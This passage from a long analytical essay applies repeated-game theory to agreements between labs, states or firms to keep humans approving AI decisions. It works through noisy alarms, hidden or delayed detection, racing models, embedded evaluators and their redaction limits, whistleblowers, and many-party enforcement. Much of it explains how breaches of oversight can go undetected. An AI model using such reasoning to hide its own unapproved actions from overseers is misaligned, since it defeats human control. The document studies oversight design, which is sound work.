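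Inspectors should collect evidence about a specific party, even if it is somewhat less accurate. A sudden rise in the speed of a conflict may suggest that someone has stopped waiting for human approval, but not which side. The logs of one army's control stations are more informative because inspectors can also use them to clear the other army.

### Why reacting faster can make things worse

When every breach is visible, a faster response always helps. With noisy evidence this is no longer true.

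*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: lowering the interest rate, shortening the time players must keep the same action, and giving them accumulated information sooner. Under imperfect monitoring, lowering the interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes always make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

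A numerical example shows why. Suppose A and B share a running score of suspicious signs. Over a year in which both comply, the score changes by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If one party breaches all year, the average change is 2. The evidence accumulates steadily, so in a single week a breach shifts the score by only about 0.04, while the standard deviation is 0.14. At the end of each period the parties look at how the score changed in that period, decide whether to punish by mutual breach, and choose their next actions. Their δ for a full year is 0.9. With the best possible cut-off for the alarm, they get the following:

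| Length of a period | Best average payoff |
|---|---|
| One week | 1.0 |
| Two weeks | 2.0 |
| One month | 2.5 |
| Three months | 2.9 |
| One year | 3.0 |
| Seven years | 1.0 |

If the parties gather evidence for a year before deciding whether to punish, they can set a cut-off that compliance almost never crosses and a breach often does. A week's evidence is so weak that any cut-off low enough to catch breaches also triggers too many mistaken punishments, and the agreement becomes worthless. A party that can breach for seven years before anyone responds gains too much to be deterred. A party that let AI react automatically to each new sign of a breach would be acting on less evidence each time, which would move it towards the top of the table.

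Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why judging a whole year of weekly data at once fails if the parties can also change their behaviour every week. A party that sees a low suspicion score in October knows it will probably pass the test in December, so it can breach fairly safely. If the score is high, each party expects the other to help bring it down, and does less itself. Both foresee this and behave worse from the start.

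Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied two firms that set output quantities, so their result applies to human oversight by analogy. They proved that the firms cannot collude if three conditions hold: noisy information arrives continuously and without sudden events, the firms can respond to it quickly, and it depends only on their total output. Even payments between the firms do not help, because a payment that discourages one firm from overproducing disturbs the other's incentives.

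A cartel of companies producing lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, had this problem. Its members first tried to monitor a target price. When prices fell, the European firms blamed the American company ADM, which was overproducing, but they could not prove it from the price alone. The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and a company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Members could now identify the offender, had a month of evidence before they acted, and used compensation instead of a price war.

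An oversight agreement could copy all three features. The sealed-record scheme for weapons already delays the evidence by months. In Abreu and colleagues' analysis, such a delay can help as long as the parties discount the future only slightly and cannot see the results early.

Some sudden events can also help sustain cooperation. Sannikov and Skrzypacz summarise results from Abreu and colleagues on signals that arrive at random moments. If the signal is bad news, meaning that it arrives more often after a breach, the parties can use it to trigger punishment and sustain limited cooperation even when they act very frequently. If it is good news, meaning that it arrives more often when parties comply, cooperation becomes impossible when they act frequently, because a short period without good news is almost no evidence of a breach. A whistleblower's report is bad news in this sense, while a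 reviewer's catching a planted error is good news, so parties should judge the results of planted-error tests over long periods.

Kandori showed in 1992 that when the length of a round and δ stay the same, more informative public signals enlarge the range of payoffs players can sustain. The danger comes from acting on small pieces of evidence as they arrive, not from better evidence itself.

### How much patience can replace evidence

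The 1994 folk theorem describes what happens as δ approaches 1 while the quality of the evidence stays fixed. A real party has a particular δ and evidence of a particular quality. In *Topics in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) identifies how the two jointly determine the prospects for cooperation as a major further topic in the field.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a limit that holds for every Nash equilibrium, whatever strategies the players use and whether the signals are public or private:

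gain from a breach ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance]

Detectability measures how much a breach changes the probabilities of the signals. For a single alarm, it equals (d − f)²/[f(1 − f)]. With f at 0.05, that is about 4.3 when d is 0.5, but only 0.002 when d is 0.06. Payoff variance matters because A has no reason to care about the alarm unless its payoff depends on whether the alarm sounds.

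Suppose again that each party has its own alarm. With the running payoffs, the formula limits the share s of rounds in which both parties comply, counting later rounds for less:

s/(1 − s) ≤ 1.6 × detectability × δ/(1 − δ)

| δ | Largest s when d = 0.5, f = 0.05 | Largest s when d = 0.06, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98% | 3% |
| 0.99 | Over 99% | 25% |
| 0.999 | Over 99% | 77% |

The weak alarm satisfies the 1994 theorem's condition on signals, but a party with a δ of 0.9 can get almost nothing from it. These figures are upper limits, so an actual agreement might achieve less.

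Shortening the rounds raises δ, since a party discounts next week much less than next year, but it also leaves less evidence in each round. In the example of the suspicious score, cutting the round from a week to a day reduces both the detectability of a breach and the discount rate per round, 1 − δ, to about a seventh, so their ratio hardly changes. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation is impossible when detectability is much smaller than the discount rate.

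They also prove a partial converse. If detectability is much larger than the discount rate, public signals identify each player separately, and no signal is extremely rare, then patient players can sustain almost any payoffs better than those of the single-round equilibrium. This helps explain why the weekly score failed. With one-week rounds, detectability in that example is about 40 times the discount rate, so the limit does not rule out cooperation. Cooperation failed because the score did not show who had breached. Separate scores for A and B could make an agreement possible again.

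In practice the parties also have to guess each other's discount factor, δ. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that do not depend on the exact value of δ, and finds that this requirement matters little when everyone sees everything but excludes more outcomes as monitoring gets worse. With poor evidence, an agreement may work for one level of patience and fail for another, so misjudging a rival's patience becomes more dangerous.

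### Collecting evidence before punishing

Auditors and anti-doping agencies rarely act on one suspicious number. The Athlete Biological Passport, for example, tracks an athlete's blood values over time, and officials impose sanctions once the whole record makes it unlikely enough that the athlete is clean. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to repeated games.

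The players in this model agree to randomise their choices in fixed proportions. Each player sees what the others did, but not the probabilities they used. Suppose a bank promises to send each loan application to a person with 80% probability and otherwise let AI decide. Its rival can see who decided each application. If people decided only 6 of the last 10, the bank may have broken its promise, or the result may be due to chance.

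In the first of Capitaine and colleagues' two methods, the rival keeps a score that starts at 1. After each of the bank's decisions, the rival estimates from the bank's earlier record how likely that kind of decision was, divides this estimate by the agreed probability, and multiplies the score by the result. The score seldom grows large if the bank keeps its promise, but it rises if the bank breaks it, because the estimates gradually fit the bank's behaviour better than the agreed probabilities do.

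With two parties and a 5% total chance of false punishment, the cut-off is 2/0.05, or 40. A bank that complies has at most a 2.5% chance of ever crossing it, however many decisions it makes. If the bank instead sent only half of its applications to people, and people made 12 of its first 24 decisions, its score would be about 53 and permanent punishment would begin.

This would solve the problem with permanent punishment described at the start of this section, where an honest pair could expect a false alarm after 20 rounds. But evidence takes time to accumulate. If a breach goes unpunished for 24 rounds, the lowest δ that sustains the agreement in the running example rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. This is a serious obstacle when a round is a year of military policy, but not when it is one loan application.

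The guarantee against missed breaches also assumes that a cheating party cheats at a constant rate. A bank could follow the rules for thousands of decisions and then start breaking them, and its good record would delay detection. The method therefore gives only an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains much by planning a steady breach from the beginning.

The second method divides the game into batches and checks at the end of each whether the proportions were close to the agreed ones. Earlier batches don't count, so a good record can't offset later cheating. The method works against any pattern of cheating and gives an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium except after a small fraction of histories. But it loses the lasting protection for honest parties, because each batch carries a small risk of a false result, and over an unlimited number of batches one becomes certain.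 The resulting punishment usually comes late enough to have little effect on average payoffs, but an honest party may still find it unacceptable.

The formal guarantee also requires very large batches. For two parties with two choices each, and an error of at most 0.1 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, Capitaine and colleagues' formula requires about 1.1 million rounds per batch. A bank with 10,000 applications a day would need 112 days to fill one. During that time the value of a future payoff may fall by no more than 0.6%, which corresponds to a yearly δ of at least 0.98. The party with a yearly δ of 0.86 falls far short of that. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, however, and smaller batches may work well in practice.

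The assumption that matters most for human oversight is that everyone sees every action accurately. Capitaine and colleagues leave only the probabilities hidden. A rival could count the applications sent to a reviewer without knowing whether the reviewer read them, and more counting would not correct a false record. The method suits commitments about shares of decisions, where trustworthy logs already exist. For other commitments, the parties would first need an observable result whose likelihood depends on human judgment, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

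## What happens when AI use inside an organisation is hidden?

Rivals can learn something from an unreliable signal, but AI use inside an organisation may produce no signal at all. A laboratory can let AI agents choose its experiments for months before outsiders see a product. A bank's rivals may never learn whether a person approved its loans.

### A breach that leaves no trace

Suppose A's breach changes nothing that B can observe, including B's own results. B then behaves as it would have if A had complied, in this round and every later one. A gains T − C and loses nothing afterwards, so B's threats cannot deter the breach, however severe the punishment and however patient both parties are. The alarm formula gives the same result, because if a breach leaves the chance of an alarm unchanged, d equals f and A's expected loss from breaching is zero for every δ.

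In the running example, a breach lowers B's payoff by 3 per round. B would presumably notice the loss but might not learn its cause. If a rival laboratory releases a much better model, the reason may be that its researchers had good ideas or that its agents ran experiments nobody approved. Some losses also arrive years after the decisions that caused them.

An agreement can therefore cover hidden decisions only if the parties arrange for breaches to leave evidence, or if A has a reason to comply that doesn't depend on B. That reason could be a domestic law or a danger to A itself.

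### What a delay costs

Often the evidence exists but arrives late. Suppose B discovers A's breach after k rounds and then breaches forever. (If k is 1, B finds out before the next round, as under perfect monitoring.) A gets T for k rounds and P from then on, which is worth

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ)

Complying is worth C/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ and comparing them shows that A complies if C ≥ T − δᵏ(T − P), or

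δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P)

The right side is 0.5 in the running example. The last column of the table covers the case where a hidden head start lasts, as it may in AI research. It assumes that each round of undiscovered breach adds 0.25 to A's payoff in every round after discovery.

| Rounds before discovery (k) | Lowest δ | Lowest δ if A keeps a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
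| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.92 | None |

With a lasting lead and a delay of eight rounds, A gets 3 per round even after B retaliates, the same as it would have got by complying. No amount of patience can therefore sustain the agreement.

Without a lasting lead, the start-up, with a yearly δ of 0.56, complies if B can discover a breach and respond within about 14 months. For the patient party, with a δ of 0.86, the limit is about four and a half years.

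A larger punishment can make up for some delay in discovery. An extra penalty of 4 in every later round doubles A's loss when B responds, from 4 to 8 per round, and so doubles the longest delay at which the agreement holds. The patient party would then comply even if discovery took nine years.

Compensation is harder to use when B takes longer to discover a breach, because A has more to repay. At a δ of 0.9, a payment of 2.2 deters a breach that B discovers after one round, but the payment has to be 10.5 if discovery takes four rounds and 26.5 if it takes eight. A would refuse to pay more than 20, because it would lose less from permanent mutual breach.

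Unscheduled checks deter breaches slightly better than scheduled ones with the same average delay, because A gives a lot of weight to the possibility that B will find out early. If B has a 25% chance of discovering an ongoing breach in each round, discovery takes four rounds on average, and A complies if δ is at least 0.80. If discovery always takes four rounds, A complies only if δ is at least 0.84.

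### Hidden progress in a dangerous race

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh analyse a similar delay in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and preparation, rises at a constant rate, slower than full speed. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Restraint means "pacing", or advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

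The following numbers have the same proportions as an example in the paper. At full speed, a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 40% a year, and its rival's development lowers that profit by 20% a year. Safety advances at half of full speed, and both firms discount the future at 60% a year, about the same as the start-up. The disaster rate is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold.

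Profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace. Because racing together adds 10 percentage points of growth, both firms prefer it if the disaster rate is below 10% a year. In that case, no equilibrium sustains permanent pacing.

If its rival paces, a firm that races adds 20 points of growth, because it gets the full benefit of its own progress. So when the disaster rate is between 10% and 20%, the firms face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off pacing together, but each would race if its rival never responded. Pacing and racing are both equilibria in this range. If its rival always races, a firm that paces does slightly worse than if it raced too, by about 1.5% in the paper's example.

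Above 20%, racing harms the racer. A firm whose rival is pacing does best to pace as well, even if nobody is watching.

When capabilities are public, the firms can sustain pacing at intermediate risk with a trigger strategy: if either departs from the agreed speed, both race forever. This works if and only if each firm prefers permanent pacing to mutual racing at every level of capability they would reach. This condition is much weaker than the running example's because the rival responds at once, so a firm gains no head start by breaking the agreement.

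The firms then get a way to hide. A new model stays internal for a fixed time before its developer releases it, and the rival sees only released models. During that time, a firm can secretly race while its rival paces. After discovery both race at the same speed, so the rival never closes the gap. Solving the paper's condition with these numbers gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

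| Disaster rate above the safety threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | None |
| 12% | 5 months |
| 15% | 16 months |
| 18% | 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

The critical lag, the longest delay in detection that restraint can survive, grows with the risk because a more dangerous technology makes a secret lead less valuable. At high enough risk, restraint survives any lag because it no longer depends on the threat of punishment. Secrecy is therefore most harmful at intermediate risk, where the danger is large enough to make restraint worthwhile but too small to deter a firm from racing alone.

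However, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, even when the risk is high. If the rival is racing, a firm that slows down gives up profit without making anyone safer, because the rival's model creates the danger. High risk thus produces an assurance game, in which each firm will hold back only if it believes the other will too.

The model is about the speed of development and contains no human reviewers, so applying it to an oversight commitment is an inference. The closest case is a laboratory that secretly removes people from research decisions to move faster. Even then, hidden AI systems in the model earn nothing and endanger nobody until release, whereas AI agents inside a real laboratory can speed up research and cause accidents immediately. Hidden capability in the model also always becomes public eventually, but a missing human approval may never come to light, which would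 make the lag infinite.

### When restraint goes unseen

A party may also need its rival to see that it has complied. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each develop a dangerous technology at full speed until deciding to stop for good. Only development creates the danger, so the risk ends when both have stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices and stops too.

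If each firm immediately sees the other's decision, both stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. That point comes when, for a firm whose rival had already stopped, the risk of going further would exceed the growth in its profit. A firm that stops there knows that the other will follow.

Slow news of a stop can undo this. In one of the paper's examples, the disaster rate is 1 per year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and the firms discount the future at 10% a year. If news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, endless racing is self-enforcing, although equilibria in which the firms stop still exist. Neither firm wants to stop first, because the disaster would probably happen before the other noticed.

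The limit falls from fifteen years to 2.5 if the firms discount at 60% and everything else is unchanged, so the result can matter even when delays are much shorter than fifteen years. When the average delay in news is much shorter than the limit, every equilibrium ends the race, and the expected overshoot beyond the ideal stopping point is roughly proportional to that delay.

Distrust has a similar effect. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that will never stop, whatever happens. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium races until disaster, even when both firms would in fact have been willing to stop. In the same example, at a 10% discount rate, a firm that puts only an 8% chance on its rival being willing to stop faces these possibilities:

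| Average delay before news of a stop | Equilibria between two willing firms |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Both race forever |
| Less than 7 months | Racing forever becomes less likely as the delay shrinks |

Faster detection at first makes it harder for the firms to stop. When detection is slow, they can agree to stop on the same day, because waiting to confirm that the other has stopped would take too long and be too dangerous. When detection is somewhat faster, each firm prefers to wait for confirmation, so neither stops. Stopping first in the hope that the rival will follow becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still. Even with instant detection, the paper's bound allows up to a 30% chance that two willing firms race forever.

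More trust has a much larger effect. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing to stop, and news takes a year on average to arrive, the chance of an endless race between two willing firms is below 2%. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said publicly that they would favour slowing down if all their competitors did. Such statements may help if rivals believe them.

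This model also concerns the speed of development. By analogy, a laboratory that restores human approval of its research decisions accepts slower progress and needs its rivals to know it has done so. An honest party therefore has its own reason to want inspections, since a rival that cannot see the restraint has no reason to match it. The analogy is imperfect because a laboratory can later drop human approval again, whereas firms in the model cannot resume development. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of doing so might support earlier stopping, but it might also sustain longer races.

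They also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped racing. This danger leaves firms with less future profit to protect, so increasing it prolongs the race. High risk therefore encourages restraint only if restraint would remove much of it. If automated decisions have already created lasting dangers, each party may see little point in being careful with the next decision.

### When each side has its own evidence

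Governments and companies often collect evidence that their rivals cannot see. Game theorists call this private monitoring, and it creates a problem even when the evidence is good.

Suppose each party has a private alarm that sometimes sounds by mistake, and the two alarms are independent. Each party has agreed to comply until its own alarm sounds and then to breach. If B expects A to follow the agreement, B will conclude that its first alarm is false. A's alarm has probably not sounded, so A is probably still complying. If B now breaches, it gains 2 in this round but risks setting off A's alarm. B would have faced the same choice if its own alarm had not sounded, and the agreement works only if B would then prefer to comply. B therefore ignores the alarm. A can predict this, so the threat of B's breach no longer deters A.

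A public alarm avoids the problem because both parties see it and each expects the other to start punishing. If the alarm were private, B would punish alone, and A would mistake the punishment for a breach.

The parties could tell each other what they have seen, but each must have a reason to report honestly. If A pays B whenever B reports a breach, B profits from false reports. If a report leads to mutual breach, B loses by reporting and will keep quiet. One solution is to make B's payoff independent of its report, for example by having A pay the fine to an international fund. B then has no reason to lie. (It has no strong reason to tell the truth either, so even a small cost of reporting could silence it.)

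When fines are paid to someone outside the pair, the pair also loses money if the report of a breach is wrong. Honest parties therefore lose as much from false alarms as they do when the punishment is for both sides to break the agreement.

Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 1998 that regular reports can support cooperation in a wide range of games with private monitoring. Takuo Sugaya proved in 2022 that players can sustain almost any payoffs above their minmax payoffs without communicating, if they are patient enough and their private signals are rich enough. But this theorem describes what happens as δ approaches 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound, which ties cooperation to the quality of evidence at a given δ, also applies to private signals, so the theorem is little help to a party with poor evidence and ordinary patience.

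Secrecy makes honest reporting even harder. A state that learns of a breach from a spy may say nothing to protect the spy. A trusted outsider would avoid these difficulties by publishing its findings, so that every party has the same evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies began to admit such outsiders in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

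METR assessed the companies from 16 February to 16 March and published the report on 19 May, about nine weeks later. That is well within the start-up's limit of 14 months. But the report does not cover the months after the assessment, and the pilot assessed the risk of misaligned agents without certifying that people had approved particular decisions.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that evaluators inside companies could shorten or eliminate the lag between internal progress and public knowledge, which would make restraint possible in more cases. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both made such arrangements.

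Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

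In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but the agreements are narrower and limit the assessors' work. A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

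| Evaluator | Scope | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
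| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

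Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its own limits as essential to the work. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that Apollo can publish something it learned from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

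The most important gap for an oversight commitment is in what the evaluators examine. thezvi objects that none of the four OpenAI assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broader role, in which evaluators could follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, talk to employees and verify that it keeps its commitments. Evaluators who did all of that could also find out whether a person had approved a training run.

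Redactions reduce the chance that a rival will learn of a breach. Suppose an evaluator has a 50% chance of finding a breach in each round, and redactions hide half of these findings from the public. With no false alarms, the lowest δ that sustains the agreement rises from 0.67 to 0.80. Rivals recover some of the lost information if the evaluator has the right to say that a redaction matters. But if compliant companies also redact heavily to protect trade secrets, rivals can infer little from a redaction.

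METR's work with Anthropic shows how much a company's own disclosures can leave out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had reported in February about the risk from automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

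In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this statement gave a central estimate just below 2, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not clearly false, but a rival that relied on it would have underestimated the speedup.

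Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes the November assessment that exposed the difference. METR interviewed staff, examined about 11 weeks of internal data up to late October, and concluded that the August report understated the acceleration. METR published this within weeks, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly because the details could show other companies how to go faster.

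Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between monitoring and security in arms control. To decide whether to keep its own promise, a rival needs a believable verdict on whether Anthropic kept its promise, but it does not need the details. An evaluator that rivals trust could publish that verdict without revealing how the company's research works.

Trust may be the harder part. The companies choose who evaluates them, and METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access to models. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October, before talks with Anthropic moved on. Both companies disputed parts of this account. The companies also worried that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, and one proposal would have barred anyone from working inside two laboratories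 at once. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for any one evaluator to compare the parties to an agreement.

### Staff who speak up and duties to disclose

Employees can reveal a breach that falls outside an evaluator's scope. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, and nobody makes false reports.

| People who know | Chance of a report within a year | Lowest yearly δ |
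|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.72 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.54 |

About 18 informed people would be enough to deter the party with a δ of 0.86. Deterring the start-up would take more than 150. These figures assume that rivals believe the report and respond within a year. The 1% is a guess, and the true figure could easily be lower, since whistleblowers risk their careers and may have signed confidentiality agreements.

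It may also fall after a dismissal. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. They dispute the company's account. thezvi notes that the case arose from work with an outside safety organisation and could discourage others from talking to evaluators. Under the November agreements, OpenAI approves in advance which employees its assessors may speak to. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Assessors can ask to speak to other staff, but an employee who wants to report a breach in confidence would have to go elsewhere.

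California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the Act. An employee who reported that AI agents were making decisions reserved for people might not qualify, because a company can break a promise to its rivals without creating a catastrophic danger or violating the Act.

The same Act requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is frequent enough for most of the examples in this section. But the Act exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so rivals don't learn what the regulator learns. For an agreement to be self-enforcing, each party would have to tell the others which reserved decisions AI had made without human approval, and an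 evaluator would need enough access to confirm it.

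## How does the number of parties change the answer?

The examples so far have had two parties, but an oversight commitment might have to bind six laboratories or twenty states. More parties mean more possible breaches and more false alarms, and each party may bear a smaller share of the harm it does.

### The threshold for n parties

Suppose n parties make the promise. Each breach gains the offender b and does total harm H, which all n parties share equally. A breach is tempting if b is more than H/n, the offender's share of the harm, and it makes the group worse off if b is less than H. When b is between H/n and H, the parties face an n-party prisoner's dilemma.

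Count a party's payoff as 0 when everyone complies. Breaching alone then pays b − H/n for one round. If the others respond by breaching forever, everyone gets b − H, so the offender loses H − b in each later round. The threat deters a breach if

b − H/n ≤ δ(H − b)/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (nb − H)/((n − 1)H)

The table uses b = 1 and H = 1.5. Its last column assumes that each party gives every other party an independent 90% chance of complying, and that a single breach in the first round ends the agreement.

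| Parties | Gain from breaching alone | Lowest δ | Lowest δ with 90% confidence in each other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.67 | None |

If every breach is visible and everyone trusts the others to start by complying, adding parties makes the agreement only somewhat harder to sustain. The threshold for δ never rises above b/H, or 0.67, so the patient party, with a δ of 0.86, would comply in a group of any size. The start-up, with a δ of 0.56, would comply in a group of up to four. Doubt about whether the others will comply has a larger effect. A party that is 90% confident in each of 19 others has only a 14% chance that all of them comply. With 90% confidence in each of the others, even the patient party would not try an agreement with more than 12 members.

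The threshold rises with n because H stays fixed, as it might when a firm that automates takes a fixed amount of business from its rivals. Some dangers aren't divided among the parties in this way. If each breach lowers every party's payoff by 0.75 regardless of the number of parties, the threshold falls from 0.33 with two parties to 0.07 with six, because the offender then suffers retaliation from five rivals instead of one.

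### When nobody knows who did it

Suppose each party's alarm has a 5% chance of sounding falsely in each round and a 50% chance of sounding if that party breaches. Suppose also that inspectors, perhaps to protect a source, announce only that at least one alarm has sounded. The parties then have to punish everyone or no one. If they respond with permanent mutual breach, the thresholds are:

| Parties | Chance of a round with no false alarm | Lowest δ |
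|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.97 |
| 6 | 74% | None |

Shorter punishments would not make the agreement sustainable among six parties. To deter a breach, they would have to be so severe that false alarms would reduce each honest party's payoff by about 0.57 per round, more than the 0.50 it gains from the agreement.

If the inspectors name the party whose alarm sounded, that party can pay a fine to the others. At a δ of 0.9, a fine of 1.85 deters a breach among six parties, and 2.47 is enough for a group of any size. A party would pay either amount because it would lose 5 if the agreement collapsed. As with two parties, fines for false alarms cost the group nothing overall.

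### How much information a large group needs

The philosopher David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not, because each would try to leave the work to the rest. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies how much patience and information a group needs to cooperate as it grows.

If nobody ever breaches by accident, one yes-or-no signal of whether anyone breached can deter breaches in a group of any size, since every breach changes the signal. But if each party sometimes breaches by mistake, independently of the others, somebody in a large group will probably have set off the signal already, so one more breach rarely changes it. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the information needed for cooperation then grows in proportion to the number of parties. They measure information by channel capacity, the most that the signals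 can reveal about what the parties did. Cooperation is impossible if the capacity per party is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ.

This result applies mainly to very large groups. With b = 1, H = 1.5, δ = 0.86 and a 5% chance of accidental breach, the formula would rule out full compliance based on a single yes-or-no signal only in groups of more than about 17,000 parties. An agreement can fail in much smaller groups, as it did with six parties and a shared alarm.

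Auditing individual parties at random is close to the best use of limited information. Suppose one team can audit one randomly chosen party per round and never makes a mistake. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the fine for a breach has to be 0.56 with two parties and 5 with six. With seven parties it would have to be 6.1, and an offender would rather let the agreement collapse than pay that much, so an agreement with more than six parties would need more inspectors.

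Collective punishment does much worse. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if the parties' future payoffs always rise and fall together, the patience required grows exponentially with the size of the group, however good the evidence is. The best collective scheme punishes everyone when the number of parties that appear to have complied falls below a threshold. In a large group, one party's choice seldom determines whether that happens. The parties could set the threshold so low that accidents almost never trigger punishment, but then the punishment would have to be enormous to deter violations.

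The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers, monitors sales and punishes individuals who break its rules. They risk searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. Producers don't seem to fear that breaking the rules would start a price war. Because the cartel has government backing, it shows that targeted punishment can work in a large group, but not that the group could enforce its rules alone.

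Protecting secrets can make targeting impossible. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, study signals that satisfy differential privacy, a standard under which changing one participant's data barely changes the published result. If the standard is strict enough for a given δ, players do little better than in a single round. An inspectorate that published only blurred industry-wide totals would protect trade secrets but remove most of the deterrent.

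A commitment with many signatories can be easier to sustain than it looks, because some of them may have nothing to gain by cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example with one seller and many buyers in which only the seller is tempted to cheat, so monitoring the seller is enough however many buyers there are. By analogy, if twenty states promise to keep humans in AI research decisions but only three have laboratories that would gain by breaking the promise, inspectors can concentrate on those three.

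### A public monitor or reports from rivals

Firms that share information about cyberattacks have a similar problem. Each benefits when others disclose how attackers got in, but loses customers and reputation when it discloses its own failures. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models this as an n-firm prisoner's dilemma. In its simplest example, a firm gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L if it discloses. No firm discloses in a single round, even when (n − 1)G is greater than L and all would be better off if everyone disclosed.

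In one version of the model, an outside monitor publishes a verdict on each firm. The verdicts can be wrong, but each one concerns a particular firm, so patient firms can sustain nearly full disclosure. In a two-firm example, a bad verdict on one firm shifts future benefits from that firm to the other, and if both get bad verdicts, neither loses.

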